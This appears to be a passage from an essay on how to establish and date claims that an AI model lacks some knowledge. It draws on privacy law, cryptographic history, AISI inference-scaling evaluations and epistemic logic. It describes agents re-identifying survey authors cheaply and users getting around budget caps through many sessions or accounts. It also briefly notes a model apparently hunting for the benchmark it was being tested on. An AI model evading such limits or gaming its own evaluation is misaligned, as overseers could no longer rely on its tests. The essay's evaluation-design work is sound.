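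On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed to keep the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the governments' text adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, said in July that the definition should stay as it is. The existing definition and the Court's relative reading of it therefore still applied at the start of December 2026.

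### An invented survey of vets

Suppose an association of 2,000 vets asks its members about their working conditions. It replaces their names with codes, keeps the key, and shares the comments. One member wrote, "I left a zoo to run the only practice on an island, and after a night of lambing my own sheep I still open at eight."

Suppose that in a group of 2,000 members, one in 100 works on an island, one in 50 has worked at a zoo, and one in 20 keeps sheep. If these facts are independent, the expected number of members who fit all three is 2,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.02, so an author who fits all three is almost certainly the only member who does. The three facts supply about 16.6 bits of information, and singling out one member of 2,000 takes only about 11.

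A description that fits one person is still not a name. To get a name, a holder needs some other source that connects the two:

| Holder | What the holder can use | Before search agents | With cheap search agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The association | The key to the codes | Personal | Personal |
| A wholesaler of animal medicines | Delivery addresses for every practice | Personal | Personal |
| A consultancy | The open web | Probably anonymous | Probably personal |
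| An archive | A computer with no network connection | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous |

The wholesaler has no key, but it delivers to only one practice on that island and knows the owner's name. Finding that name takes a minute, with or without AI.

The consultancy wants statistics on working hours. A few years ago, it would have had to pay someone to search for each author. At four hours per comment and $50 an hour, the search would have cost $200 per comment, or $400,000 for the whole survey. If one search in four succeeded, the cost would have been $800 per person identified. A regulator could reasonably call that a disproportionate effort and treat the comments as anonymous when the consultancy holds them.

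At $2 a comment, within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid, an agent could search for all 2,000 authors for $4,000. If it succeeded one time in four, as it did with the people who wanted their CVs reviewed, it would identify 500 vets at $8 each. At 90% precision, it would also produce about 56 wrong names. Cost and time no longer offer much protection, even though the comments themselves haven't changed. The consultancy could reply that it has no interest in who the vets are and that its contract forbids it to find out. That might persuade a regulator, although a contractual promise is weaker than a legal prohibition.

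The archive's computer has only the comments and the weights of the model it runs. If neither contains anything that connects the island practice with its owner, the model can't infer the name. But if the model's training text included a newspaper profile of a zoo vet who moved to an island, it might supply the name at once. A regulator would also want to know how easily the archive's staff could copy a comment to a machine with web access. If it took them a minute, the open web would probably count among the means reasonably likely to be used, and the archive would be in the same position as the consultancy.

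The association could protect the author better by deleting the mentions of the zoo and the sheep before sharing the comment, which would leave about 20 vets who work on islands as possible authors. But the wholesaler could still identify the author from "the only practice on an island", so the association would have to remove that phrase as well.

It would also have to do this before sending out the comments, since it cannot edit copies that others already hold. Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, and Recital 26 refers to the technology available at the time of processing. So a consultancy that found the comments anonymous in 2022 and still stores them would need to check again.

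## How long a claim of absence lasts

Cryptographers have long faced the same problem as the consultancy. When they say that nobody can read an encrypted message, they nearly always mean that nobody can read it with a certain amount of computing and the methods known at the time. Several famous claims of absence of this kind are old enough that we know how they turned out.

### Secrets with a budget and a date

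In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* described RSA, an encryption method that anyone able to factor a large enough number can break. RSA's inventors supplied an encrypted English sentence with a 129-digit number, RSA-129, and offered $100 to the first person to decode it. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. His stated assumptions were the best algorithm then known and a machine that needed one nanosecond to multiply two such numbers and take the remainder. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, named after the decoded sentence, describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored RSA-129 in April 1994.

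Faster computers cannot explain Rivest's error, because by 1994 nobody had built a machine as fast as the one he imagined. Atkins and colleagues calculated that a newer algorithm, the elliptic curve method, would have given that imaginary machine a fair chance of finding the factors in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, equivalent to factoring methods doubling in speed every three and a half months for 17 years. They also suspected that Rivest had miscounted some zeros and should have written 4 quadrillion years, but this correction would have made little difference.

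Atkins and colleagues used another new algorithm, the quadratic sieve, which extends the trick of writing 8,051 as 90² − 7². It looks for numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by r, the number to be factored. Then r divides (x − y)(x + y), and about half the time x − y shares a prime factor with r. Their first three pairs failed, and the fourth gave the factors. Hardware did matter at this stage, since about 600 contributors ran most of the search on more than 1,600 machines for just under 220 days.

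Forecasts were much more accurate when the algorithm stayed the same and the numbers to be factored were only slightly longer. Researchers used the work needed for a 116-digit number to predict that a 120-digit one would take 950 mips years, and it took about 825. (A mips year is the work a machine running a million instructions per second does in a year.) A similar extrapolation gave 4,200 mips years for RSA-129, which took roughly 4,000 to 6,000. Atkins and colleagues still advised against firm predictions about the 512-bit numbers then in common use, partly because a newer algorithm was already overtaking theirs.

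Rivest designed another puzzle, LCS35, in 1999, this time to require a fixed number of steps in a fixed order. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding computers doesn't speed up the work (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*).

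With n = 77, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 30 powers. The fifth squaring gives 2³², so it leaves the same remainder as 2², which is 4. Rivest could use this shortcut to compute the answer in advance, and so could anyone who factored n.

Rivest expected the real puzzle, with its roughly 80 trillion squarings, to take 35 years, which would have required about 72,000 squarings per second. ScienceBlogs (2019) reported that Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 3.3 years, and that a US team led by Simon Peffers finished a few days later after two months of computing. Fabrot averaged about 770,000 squarings per second on an ordinary computer. Peffers's team averaged about 15 million on a special chip they programmed for the job, so better tools made the work about 20 times faster.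 Rivest has since set a harder puzzle, which he expects to take at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

Standards bodies now plan for such surprises by setting dates for retiring keys. The US agency NIST measures a key's strength in bits, where 112 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² operations. NIST's 2024 draft, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, tells organisations to plan for changes caused by broken algorithms or more powerful computing. The draft would raise the minimum strength from 112 to 128 bits at the end of 2030 (Archer, 2024, *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*). This increase would multiply an attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

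Longer keys would not help much against a large quantum computer, which could factor numbers by a far faster method. Nobody is known to have built one big enough, but in October 2026 NIST published its final plan for replacing the algorithms such a computer would break, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030, which means that people who still use them accept a known risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035, and federal agencies have earlier milestones in 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

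Retiring an encryption key does not protect messages that someone has already copied. Releasing a model's weights creates the same problem, because people can keep running the model with larger inference budgets after the developer's claim about it has expired.

### How success grows with the budget

No theory predicts how many tokens a language model needs to work out a given fact, so evaluators have to measure this by letting models run longer and counting the tasks they solve.

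The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular did this for hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, whereas many earlier ones soon stopped improving as the budget grew.

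AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a developer had set ε at 10%, the absence claim would have passed at 2 million tokens but failed before the budget reached 4 million.

These are averages over many tasks, and a single fact may not follow a smooth curve. A model might make no progress for tens of millions of tokens and then succeed, as Claude did with BrowseComp. The average rises steadily because different tasks need different amounts of work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, an agent needed millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets the agent complete some longer tasks.

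McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared six models on five other benchmarks. They let the models submit as many as 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. The last column below divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
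|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

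The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the budget hardly increased, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off by 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. The FrontierMath evidence is thin because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

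AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. McFadyen and colleagues' results partly support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they weren't. Feedback made no significant difference on three of the other benchmarks, perhaps because models could already test their own answers on some of them. A developer who tests whether a model lacks certain knowledge, but gives it no feedback, may therefore underestimate what the model could do for someone who can check its answers.

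A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened because the model apparently could not get any further, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview's curve flattened close to the maximum score. One model's plateau is therefore poor evidence of how its successor will perform.

Some published curves end before performance plateaus. AISI limits its routine hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can handle. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expects performance would still improve with more.

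### How fast budgets grow

The number of tokens people can afford depends on how much they spend and on the price per token. If spending doubles every s months and the price halves every p months, the affordable budget doubles every d months, where:

1/d = 1/s + 1/p

In a hypothetical case where spending doubles every 12 months and the price halves every 6, 1/d = 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so the budget doubles every four months, which is shorter than either of the other two periods. AISI also notes that a falling price per token gradually makes larger budgets affordable to more people.

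Spending can grow much faster than that. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives a figure of $2,400 a day at list prices. If the two figures are comparable, spending roughly quadrupled in about three months, doubling about every six weeks. But OpenAI isn't a typical customer, and its researchers may have been giving agents more tasks rather than using more tokens for each task.

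In October their agents also completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. OpenAI's models improved over the same months, so these figures can't show how much of the progress came from larger budgets.

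Readers may want to take d from a better-known trend, the growth in AI models' time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

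But a time horizon is a test result that depends partly on the token budget. AISI found that horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so better models must account for that growth. A larger budget can also lengthen the same model's horizon. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon, measured at 80% success, from about 2 hours to 14.

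The token budget also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, The Decoder reports that horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million. Using METR's 3.6 months as d assumes that budgets grow at the same rate as the tasks models can complete, which there is no particular reason to expect.

### Estimating the expiry date

Suppose a developer has tested a model with a budget of B* and found no sign of the knowledge in question. People currently use a budget of B₀, which doubles every d months. After t months they will use:

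B(t) = B₀ × 2^(t/d)

The claim expires when B(t) reaches B*. Solving for t gives:

t = d × log₂(B*/B₀)

With d = 4 months, a 38-fold margin (the ratio between Claude's longest BrowseComp run and the median) lasts 4 × 5.25 = 21 months. A 100-fold margin lasts about 27. The developer would have to test with 2.6 times as many tokens to gain those six months, because each doubling of the test budget adds only d months. The result also depends heavily on d:

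| Margin (B*/B₀) | Budgets double every 1.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 5 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| 38 | 8 months | 21 months | 63 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 27 months | 80 months |
| 1,000 | 15 months | 40 months | 120 months |

Cryptographers can use the same formula with spare bits of strength in place of the logarithm, since each bit doubles the work an attack requires. The 16 bits between 112 and 128 would last 32 years if attackers' computing power doubled every two years and nobody found a better attack.

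B₀ should be the largest budget anyone is likely to use, which can be far above the average. OpenAI's heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median. If budgets per task differ by as much and d is four months, a developer who set B₀ at the median would put the expiry date about 13 months too late for the heaviest users. t can also be negative. If a developer tests with 2.5 million tokens when people already use 50 million, t is −17 months, which means the claim expired before the developer made it.

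Large margins are expensive to test. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive just under $60. To be 95% confident that a success rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 runs with no successes. Unsuccessful runs tend to use the whole budget, so 300 of them might cost close to $60 each, or $18,000 for one fact. If 50 million tokens were already the normal budget, testing with a 38-fold margin would cost about $680,000 at the same price per token.

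A cheaper approach would be to predict results at large budgets from runs with small ones, though AISI lists this as an open question. If the success rate is p at the current budget and rises by s points with each doubling, it will reach ε after:

t = d × (ε − p) / s

In AISI's example, p is 5% at 2 million tokens and s is 5.4 points. If d is four months, a claim with ε = 10% would fail after about 3.7 months. The record of factoring suggests that such extrapolation can work over a few doublings while the method stays the same. Extrapolation would probably miss a fact that a model works out only after a long run of failures, because the measured p and s would both be zero.

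### When the estimate fails

Expiry means only that the test no longer covers the budgets people use. The model may still be unable to produce the fact long after the claim expires. The claim may also become false long before it expires, because the formula assumes that only the budget changes.

A new tool or a leaked document can immediately make a claim of absence false, however large the margin was. With web search, the mathematics model needed only one query, and reading a leaked file that stated the answer would take it perhaps a few thousand tokens.

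A claim of absence may also stop holding when the model is replaced. Strictly, it covers only one model, but a developer will probably want to rely on it after an upgrade. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how quickly results can change between models. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

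Improvement in models can be converted very roughly into growth in budgets. In AISI's tests, a 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the horizon 7-fold, so doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times the budget, or 1.5 budget doublings. Better models doubled the horizon at a fixed budget in about three months, at the slow end of The Decoder's range, which is equivalent to about one budget doubling every two months. Combined with a budget that doubles every four months, this gives an effective doubling time of about 1.3 months, so a 38-fold margin lasts 7 months instead of 21. This calculation comes from hacking tasks, and nobody has made similar measurements for inferences about people.

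The formula is too pessimistic about facts that the available data do not determine, such as the result of the unrecorded coin toss, because it sets an expiry date even for claims that a model lacks those facts. More computation may also add very little for some facts that the data do determine, as on HealthBench, although results might start improving again with a better model.

Suppose the developer of the mathematics model adds a random delay of several hours to each file's timestamp, leaving the daily pattern faint but still present. The developer normally allows the model 20,000 tokens and tests it with 760,000. Even with the larger budget, the model cannot work out how long people's working day is or which of two equally common names the developer's office cat has. With d at four months, both claims of absence expire after 21 months. A still larger budget might well let the model work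 out the length of the working day, but never the cat's name, because nothing in the files reveals it. The developer would have to examine the files to discover this difference, because the model failed both questions at every budget tested.

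## Whether a claim of absence must name a budget and a toolset

After the developer blurred the timestamps, the mathematics model's files still weakly implied the length of people's working day. One could argue that the model already knew this and had not yet worked it out, which would make the claim of absence false from the start, or that it would know only after finishing the calculation, so the claim was true until the budget grew enough to finish it. Whether a claim of absence must name a budget and a toolset depends partly on which view is right.

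### Whether a fact one could work out is a fact one knows

People can believe something, such as that they have heads, without thinking about it. *Belief*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example and points out that only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished beliefs that a person already holds from dispositions to form new ones. Most adults would agree immediately that 7,412 is greater than 38, but they have probably never considered it, so presumably they have only a disposition to believe it.

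A model with a scratchpad can have both stored answers and the ability to work answers out. The model that named the tenth king of Nepal after reading a list of the first nine had already stored the name, while a model that factors 8,051 step by step probably had only the ability to reach the answer. In both cases an observer sees the model write for a while and then answer correctly. If the model has to search the web, it will form the right belief only if someone has published the answer.

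Computer scientists met the same problem in describing what a program knows. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) separates an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actively holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. Wu and colleagues' set Ω(K, R), which contains whatever a model could deduce from its stored facts, is roughly a set of implicit beliefs. If a developer deletes only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, that fact is no longer an explicit belief of the model but remains an implicit one.

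In the standard formal model of implicit knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation consistent with the agent's information. In the earlier notation, an agent with data D implicitly knows the value of K when H(K | D) = 0. By this definition, anyone who sees the number 8,051 knows its factors, and everyone knows every theorem of logic. Researchers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

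The definition is still useful for some purposes. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) argued that an external notion of knowledge like this one, based only on information, seemed the most relevant for designing and analysing complex systems. They also showed that its properties depend on assumptions about the system, such as whether it is deterministic. A developer could use the definition to ask what the best possible reasoner might extract from a set of files, but it greatly overstates what a particular model knows.

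### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, offered a definition that takes computation into account. They divided an agent's state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. Given a statement φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xφ, under this condition:

Xφ holds if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

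"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. An algorithm is sound if its definite answers are always right, and complete if it always gives a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is never wrong.

Halpern and colleagues use two blackjack players to show that knowledge can differ for two reasons. A naive player applies a simple rule to the cards on the table. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and follows a better rule, and so has both more data and a better algorithm. A developer who filters training text mainly limits a model's data, and one who limits its tokens mainly limits its algorithm, but the boundary is not always clear. Halpern and colleagues noted that a cryptographic key can be treated either as data or as part of the decryption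 procedure. A network's weights are at least as hard to divide into data and algorithm.

They also explained why it is not enough for a suitable algorithm to exist. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" gives the right answer, but someone who can run both doesn't know the answer unless they know which program to trust. Similarly, if a model makes ten guesses at the length of the working day, one will probably be right, but the model doesn't know which. A user who can check the guesses can find the right one, so a claim of absence should specify whether the model gets feedback.

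In this framework an algorithm must finish within one round, and longer calculations are spread over successive states. A scratchpad works similarly, because each token the model writes becomes part of the data for the next step. The answer can change from "?" to "Yes" after enough steps, even though the weights and original files are the same.

An agent can also fail to notice what its data imply. Halpern and colleagues described a program that keeps resending a message until it receives an acknowledgement. It never checks whether a message from a third machine already implies that the first one arrived. Similarly, a model may not have inferred the length of the working day because it never checked the timestamps, and asking it how long the day is may be enough to make it check.

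Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extended the framework to randomised algorithms that sometimes make mistakes, and treated their answers as evidence. A developer could apply this idea by changing the files. Suppose the model answers "eight hours" in 70% of runs with the original timestamps, but in only 10% after the developer rewrites them to show a six-hour day. The answer is seven times as likely when the files support it, so the model is probably using them. If it answered "eight hours" in 70% of runs with both sets of files, it probably stored the answer or had some other reason to favour that number.

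### Notebooks and calculators

These definitions place an agent's knowledge inside the agent, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some of it can be outside. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. They held that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

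The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument for the extended mind into two parts. One concerns processing, such as a calculation done on a calculator that someone always carries. The other concerns beliefs, such as the addresses in Otto's notebook. A model's code interpreter resembles the calculator, and the files its developer supplies resemble the notebook.

Otto's notebook is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary. A file of notes that a model reads at the start of every task could meet most of these conditions. Web search usually would not, and Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would qualify for most people. Karpathy's screenshots of the news did not meet the trust condition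 because Gemini 3 could read the date in them but did not accept it.

Clark and Chalmers also described a physically identical twin of Otto whose notebook lists the wrong street. On their view, the twins have different beliefs. Two copies of a model with the same weights but different notes would be in the same position. Many people will find it more natural to say that Otto only knows where to look. A developer doesn't need to decide which description is right, because the two copies will give different answers either way. A user learns little from an absence claim that covers only the weights if the model always has a file of notes.

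### Messages that convey no knowledge

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) defined the knowledge in a message relative to the receiver's computing resources. Under their definition, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not have done alone. A hundred random bits carry 100 bits of Shannon information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have flipped a coin 100 times.

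They illustrated this with a reporter who is deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can sit at a typewriter and make up conversations that are just like the real ones would be, the call is pointless. If the reporter's inventions differ from real conversations, the officer may have something to add. To measure how much, they considered efficient programs that try to tell imitation conversations from real ones:

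The officer conveys at most f bits of knowledge if some efficient program can produce imitations that no efficient test can distinguish from real conversations with an advantage greater than 1 − 2^(−f).

The test's advantage is the rate at which it labels real conversations as real minus the rate at which it labels imitations as real. The test must do essentially no better than chance when f is 0, but its advantage can be as much as three quarters when f is 2.

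A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and, as Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, explained, teaches them nothing else. The journal version of the original paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), contains such a proof for the statement that one number is a square modulo another. Suppose Ada wants to convince Ben that some whole number, when squared and divided by 77, leaves a remainder of 23. She knows that 10 works, because 10² = 77 + 23, but she wants to keep it secret. They proceed as follows:

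- Ada picks a random number, say 9. Its square is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4, so she sends Ben the number 4.
- Ben flips a coin and tells her the result.
- If it is heads, Ada sends 9, and Ben checks that 9² leaves 4.
- If it is tails, Ada multiplies 9 by her secret 10 and sends the remainder, 13. Ben checks that 13² and 4 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 15.

If 23 were not a square modulo 77, Ada could not have an answer ready for both results, so she would fail at least half the time. After 20 successful rounds with new random numbers, the chance that she has been bluffing is less than one in a million.

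Ben learns nothing about the number 10 because he could have written the same record himself. He flips the coin first. If it is tails, he chooses 13 and calculates which number, multiplied by 23, leaves the same remainder as 13². He can quickly find that number, 4, without knowing Ada's secret. His invented record, "4, tails, 13", is identical to a real one. With a modulus as small as 77, Ben could find 10 by trying every possibility. With a 617-digit modulus, nobody knows a practical way to find the secret, and Ada's messages would not help him.

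The proof would fail if Ada used 9 twice. Ben might then get heads once and tails once, and receive both 9 and 13. He could work out that multiplying 9 by 10 leaves a remainder of 13, which gives him the secret, though neither number reveals it alone. Similarly, a developer who checks a model's documents one at a time could miss information that they reveal only in combination.

The 1989 paper also describes a simpler procedure that is safe only with an honest receiver. The receiver sends a list of numbers, and the prover answers whether each one is a square. An honest receiver constructed the list and already knows the answers, but a dishonest one could add 42 and learn whether it is a square, which might be hard to work out alone. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required a zero-knowledge proof to be safe with every efficient receiver, even one that breaks the rules or has extra information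 from elsewhere.

The same standard would make sense for a model's tools. A developer may give a mathematics model a search engine to look up theorems, but the model can also use it to search for information about working hours. Whether a set of files adds to a model's knowledge also depends on the knowledge it already has, so files that are safe with one model may not be safe with its successor.

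Goldwasser and colleagues defined several strengths of protection. In a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the imitations have exactly the same probabilities as real records, so nobody could tell them apart even with unlimited time. In a computational one, they may differ, but no efficient test can find the difference, so the records might reveal something to a person with enough time. The procedure with Ada and Ben is perfect, so its records will remain useless to Ben however fast computers become.

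A developer can test only the models and methods that exist, so its evidence is weaker than a cryptographic proof, which covers all efficient receivers but sometimes assumes that certain problems are hard. Zero knowledge concerns only what a message adds, so it doesn't protect a fact the model can get elsewhere.

### The case for always naming a budget and a toolset

Halpern and colleagues, like Goldwasser and colleagues, treated knowledge as relative to computing resources. If they were right, a claim that a model lacks some knowledge is incomplete unless it specifies those resources, much as a boiling point for water is incomplete without the air pressure. The mathematics model had three very different success rates under three sets of conditions, and none of them is the correct rate for the model in general.

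People who discuss such systems often have limits in mind without stating them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation working on the risks of advanced AI. In the comments, one reader explained that a design which lacks X should also have an "inability to trivially create X from scratch". Another found this close to untenable, because any working agent must be able to draw inferences about its surroundings. The reply was that "trivially" was the important word. An AI with unlimited computation and the ability to run experiments could eventually work out how people think, so the relevant questions are how long it would take, how obvious the experiments would be and how much the AI knew to begin with.

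The claim that a model cannot "trivially" work something out implies a budget without specifying its size. Two people can agree with the claim while one is thinking of a thousand tokens and the other of ten million. European data protection law has a similar difficulty with its reference to means "reasonably likely to be used".

The reply also raised the question of whether anyone would notice a model recovering a fact, which a budget and a toolset do not cover. The transcript of Claude's long BrowseComp run showed Claude looking for a benchmark, so a developer watching could have stopped it. If a model can recover a fact only by a long and conspicuous process, its ignorance may be good enough for practical purposes, provided that someone is reading the transcripts.

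### Claims that hold at any budget

But some claims don't depend on how long a model thinks, such as the claim that the mathematics model cannot work out which of two names the developer's cat has. In general, if D is everything the model can obtain with toolset T:

If the data available to a model, including anything its tools can return, carries no information about the answer to a question, then the model's chance of producing the correct answer is no higher than the probability of the most likely answer, however large its budget.

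The claim of absence applies to a single guess, since a model allowed two guesses will get the cat's name right. With that condition, the developer can leave out the budget.

The toolset is harder to leave out. The claim about the cat fails if the model can search the developer's social media accounts or read a vet's bill. A claim about a fact that no tool can reach, such as the result of a fair lottery draw that has not happened yet, needs no toolset. It does need a date, because a tool could find the result after the draw.

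Knowing what is in D is also a problem. Kurt Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, develops a theory of "circumscriptive ignorance", which formalises what an agent doesn't know by limiting the information available to it. In theory, one can list an agent's information and work out what doesn't follow from it. A developer with 3,000 files can't be as sure that the list is complete. The files might contain details the developer hasn't noticed, such as word problems about trains full of commuters, or comments that become shorter towards the end of the afternoon.

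Claims about stored knowledge also depend on a budget, even though the weights are the same however long the model runs. Stored knowledge is what a model can state without long reasoning, documents or tools, so the definition already includes a small budget and no tools. The size of that budget matters because models can state some stored facts only after writing out their reasoning.

A developer could instead claim that no training document mentioned a subject. This claim is about the past, so it needs neither a budget nor a toolset, and if true, it will remain true. But it may be hard to establish, as Liu discovered with the classical Chinese books, and it describes only the training text, not what a model could learn from a document supplied later.

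Defenders of unqualified claims are right that some claims of absence need not name a budget. Such claims require good evidence that the model's data contain no trace of the fact, and that evidence will nearly always depend on which tools and documents the model has.

### Users who exceed the tested budget

Some people would object that even a claim that names a budget and a toolset is too weak to support a safety argument. A developer may show that a model can't work out a fact with ten million tokens, but the danger comes from someone who uses a hundred million. The history of factoring records and the growth of inference budgets both suggest that someone eventually will.

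A low failure rate per task can still produce many failures when a service has many users. Suppose a service handles 10,000 tasks a day, and the developer has shown that fewer than 1% of them would reveal a dangerous fact too specific to guess. That still allows up to 100 failures a day. To keep the chance of even one failure in 10,000 independent tasks below 1%, the failure rate per task has to be about one in a million. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about three million runs without a failure, which would cost $180 million at $60 per run.

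How serious the objection is depends on why the model is kept ignorant. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the developers want to audit a particular plan. They know how much computation the system used to produce it and which files it had. A claim that covers those conditions is enough, even if someone uses more tokens next year on another plan. A model that works continuously for years needs a claim that holds for that whole time. If the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from users, some of them will try to get around the limits.

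One answer is for the developer to test the model with a certain budget and toolset, then run it on a server that allows nothing more. The claim can then no longer become outdated through gradual increases in the budget, because someone has to decide to raise the cap. This is much better than relying on users to stay within the tested conditions, but it has several gaps.

A user can split a large task across many small sessions. If each session has a 0.5% chance of producing a fact, 200 independent sessions have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and a user who can recognise the right answer can then pick it out. The user can also copy notes from one session into the next, so that many short sessions approach one long run. A cap on computation therefore has to cover each user's total use, not just each session, and even then the user may get around it by opening several accounts.

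Users can also get around restrictions on tools. If a model has no web search, a user can still paste in search results. The developer could prevent this by accepting input only in a formal language, which might be practical for a mathematics model but hardly for a general assistant. Server-side caps don't apply to open-weight models, because users run them on their own machines.

Keeping a model to a small budget may also limit its usefulness too much. Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis used 1,550 times the mathematics model's original token allowance. A restricted model built to prove difficult theorems would lose much of its value under such a limit.

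It would be better to restrict such a model's data and tools tightly and let it reason for longer. If a script stamps every file at midnight, the model can't infer working hours from the timestamps at any budget. The developer then relies mainly on the information being absent, and only secondarily on the model being unable to find it. This would not work for facts that follow from mathematics alone, such as whether 333 is prime, but most facts about how people live can't be derived that way. The developer should still test with a large budget, in case the files contain a trace that nobody noticed.

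### A claim filled in

A claim of absence needs a list of changes that would make its evidence out of date. The list should include new tools and files, because they can add data, and new weights, because the next model may be better at using the same data. It should also include changes to the software around the model, since letting the model create subagents can multiply the real budget while the stated one stays the same.

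The developer should also check that the test can detect the information when it is present. A model that fails to infer the working day from cleaned files may simply be bad at the test, so the developer should first see whether it succeeds on files with the original timestamps.

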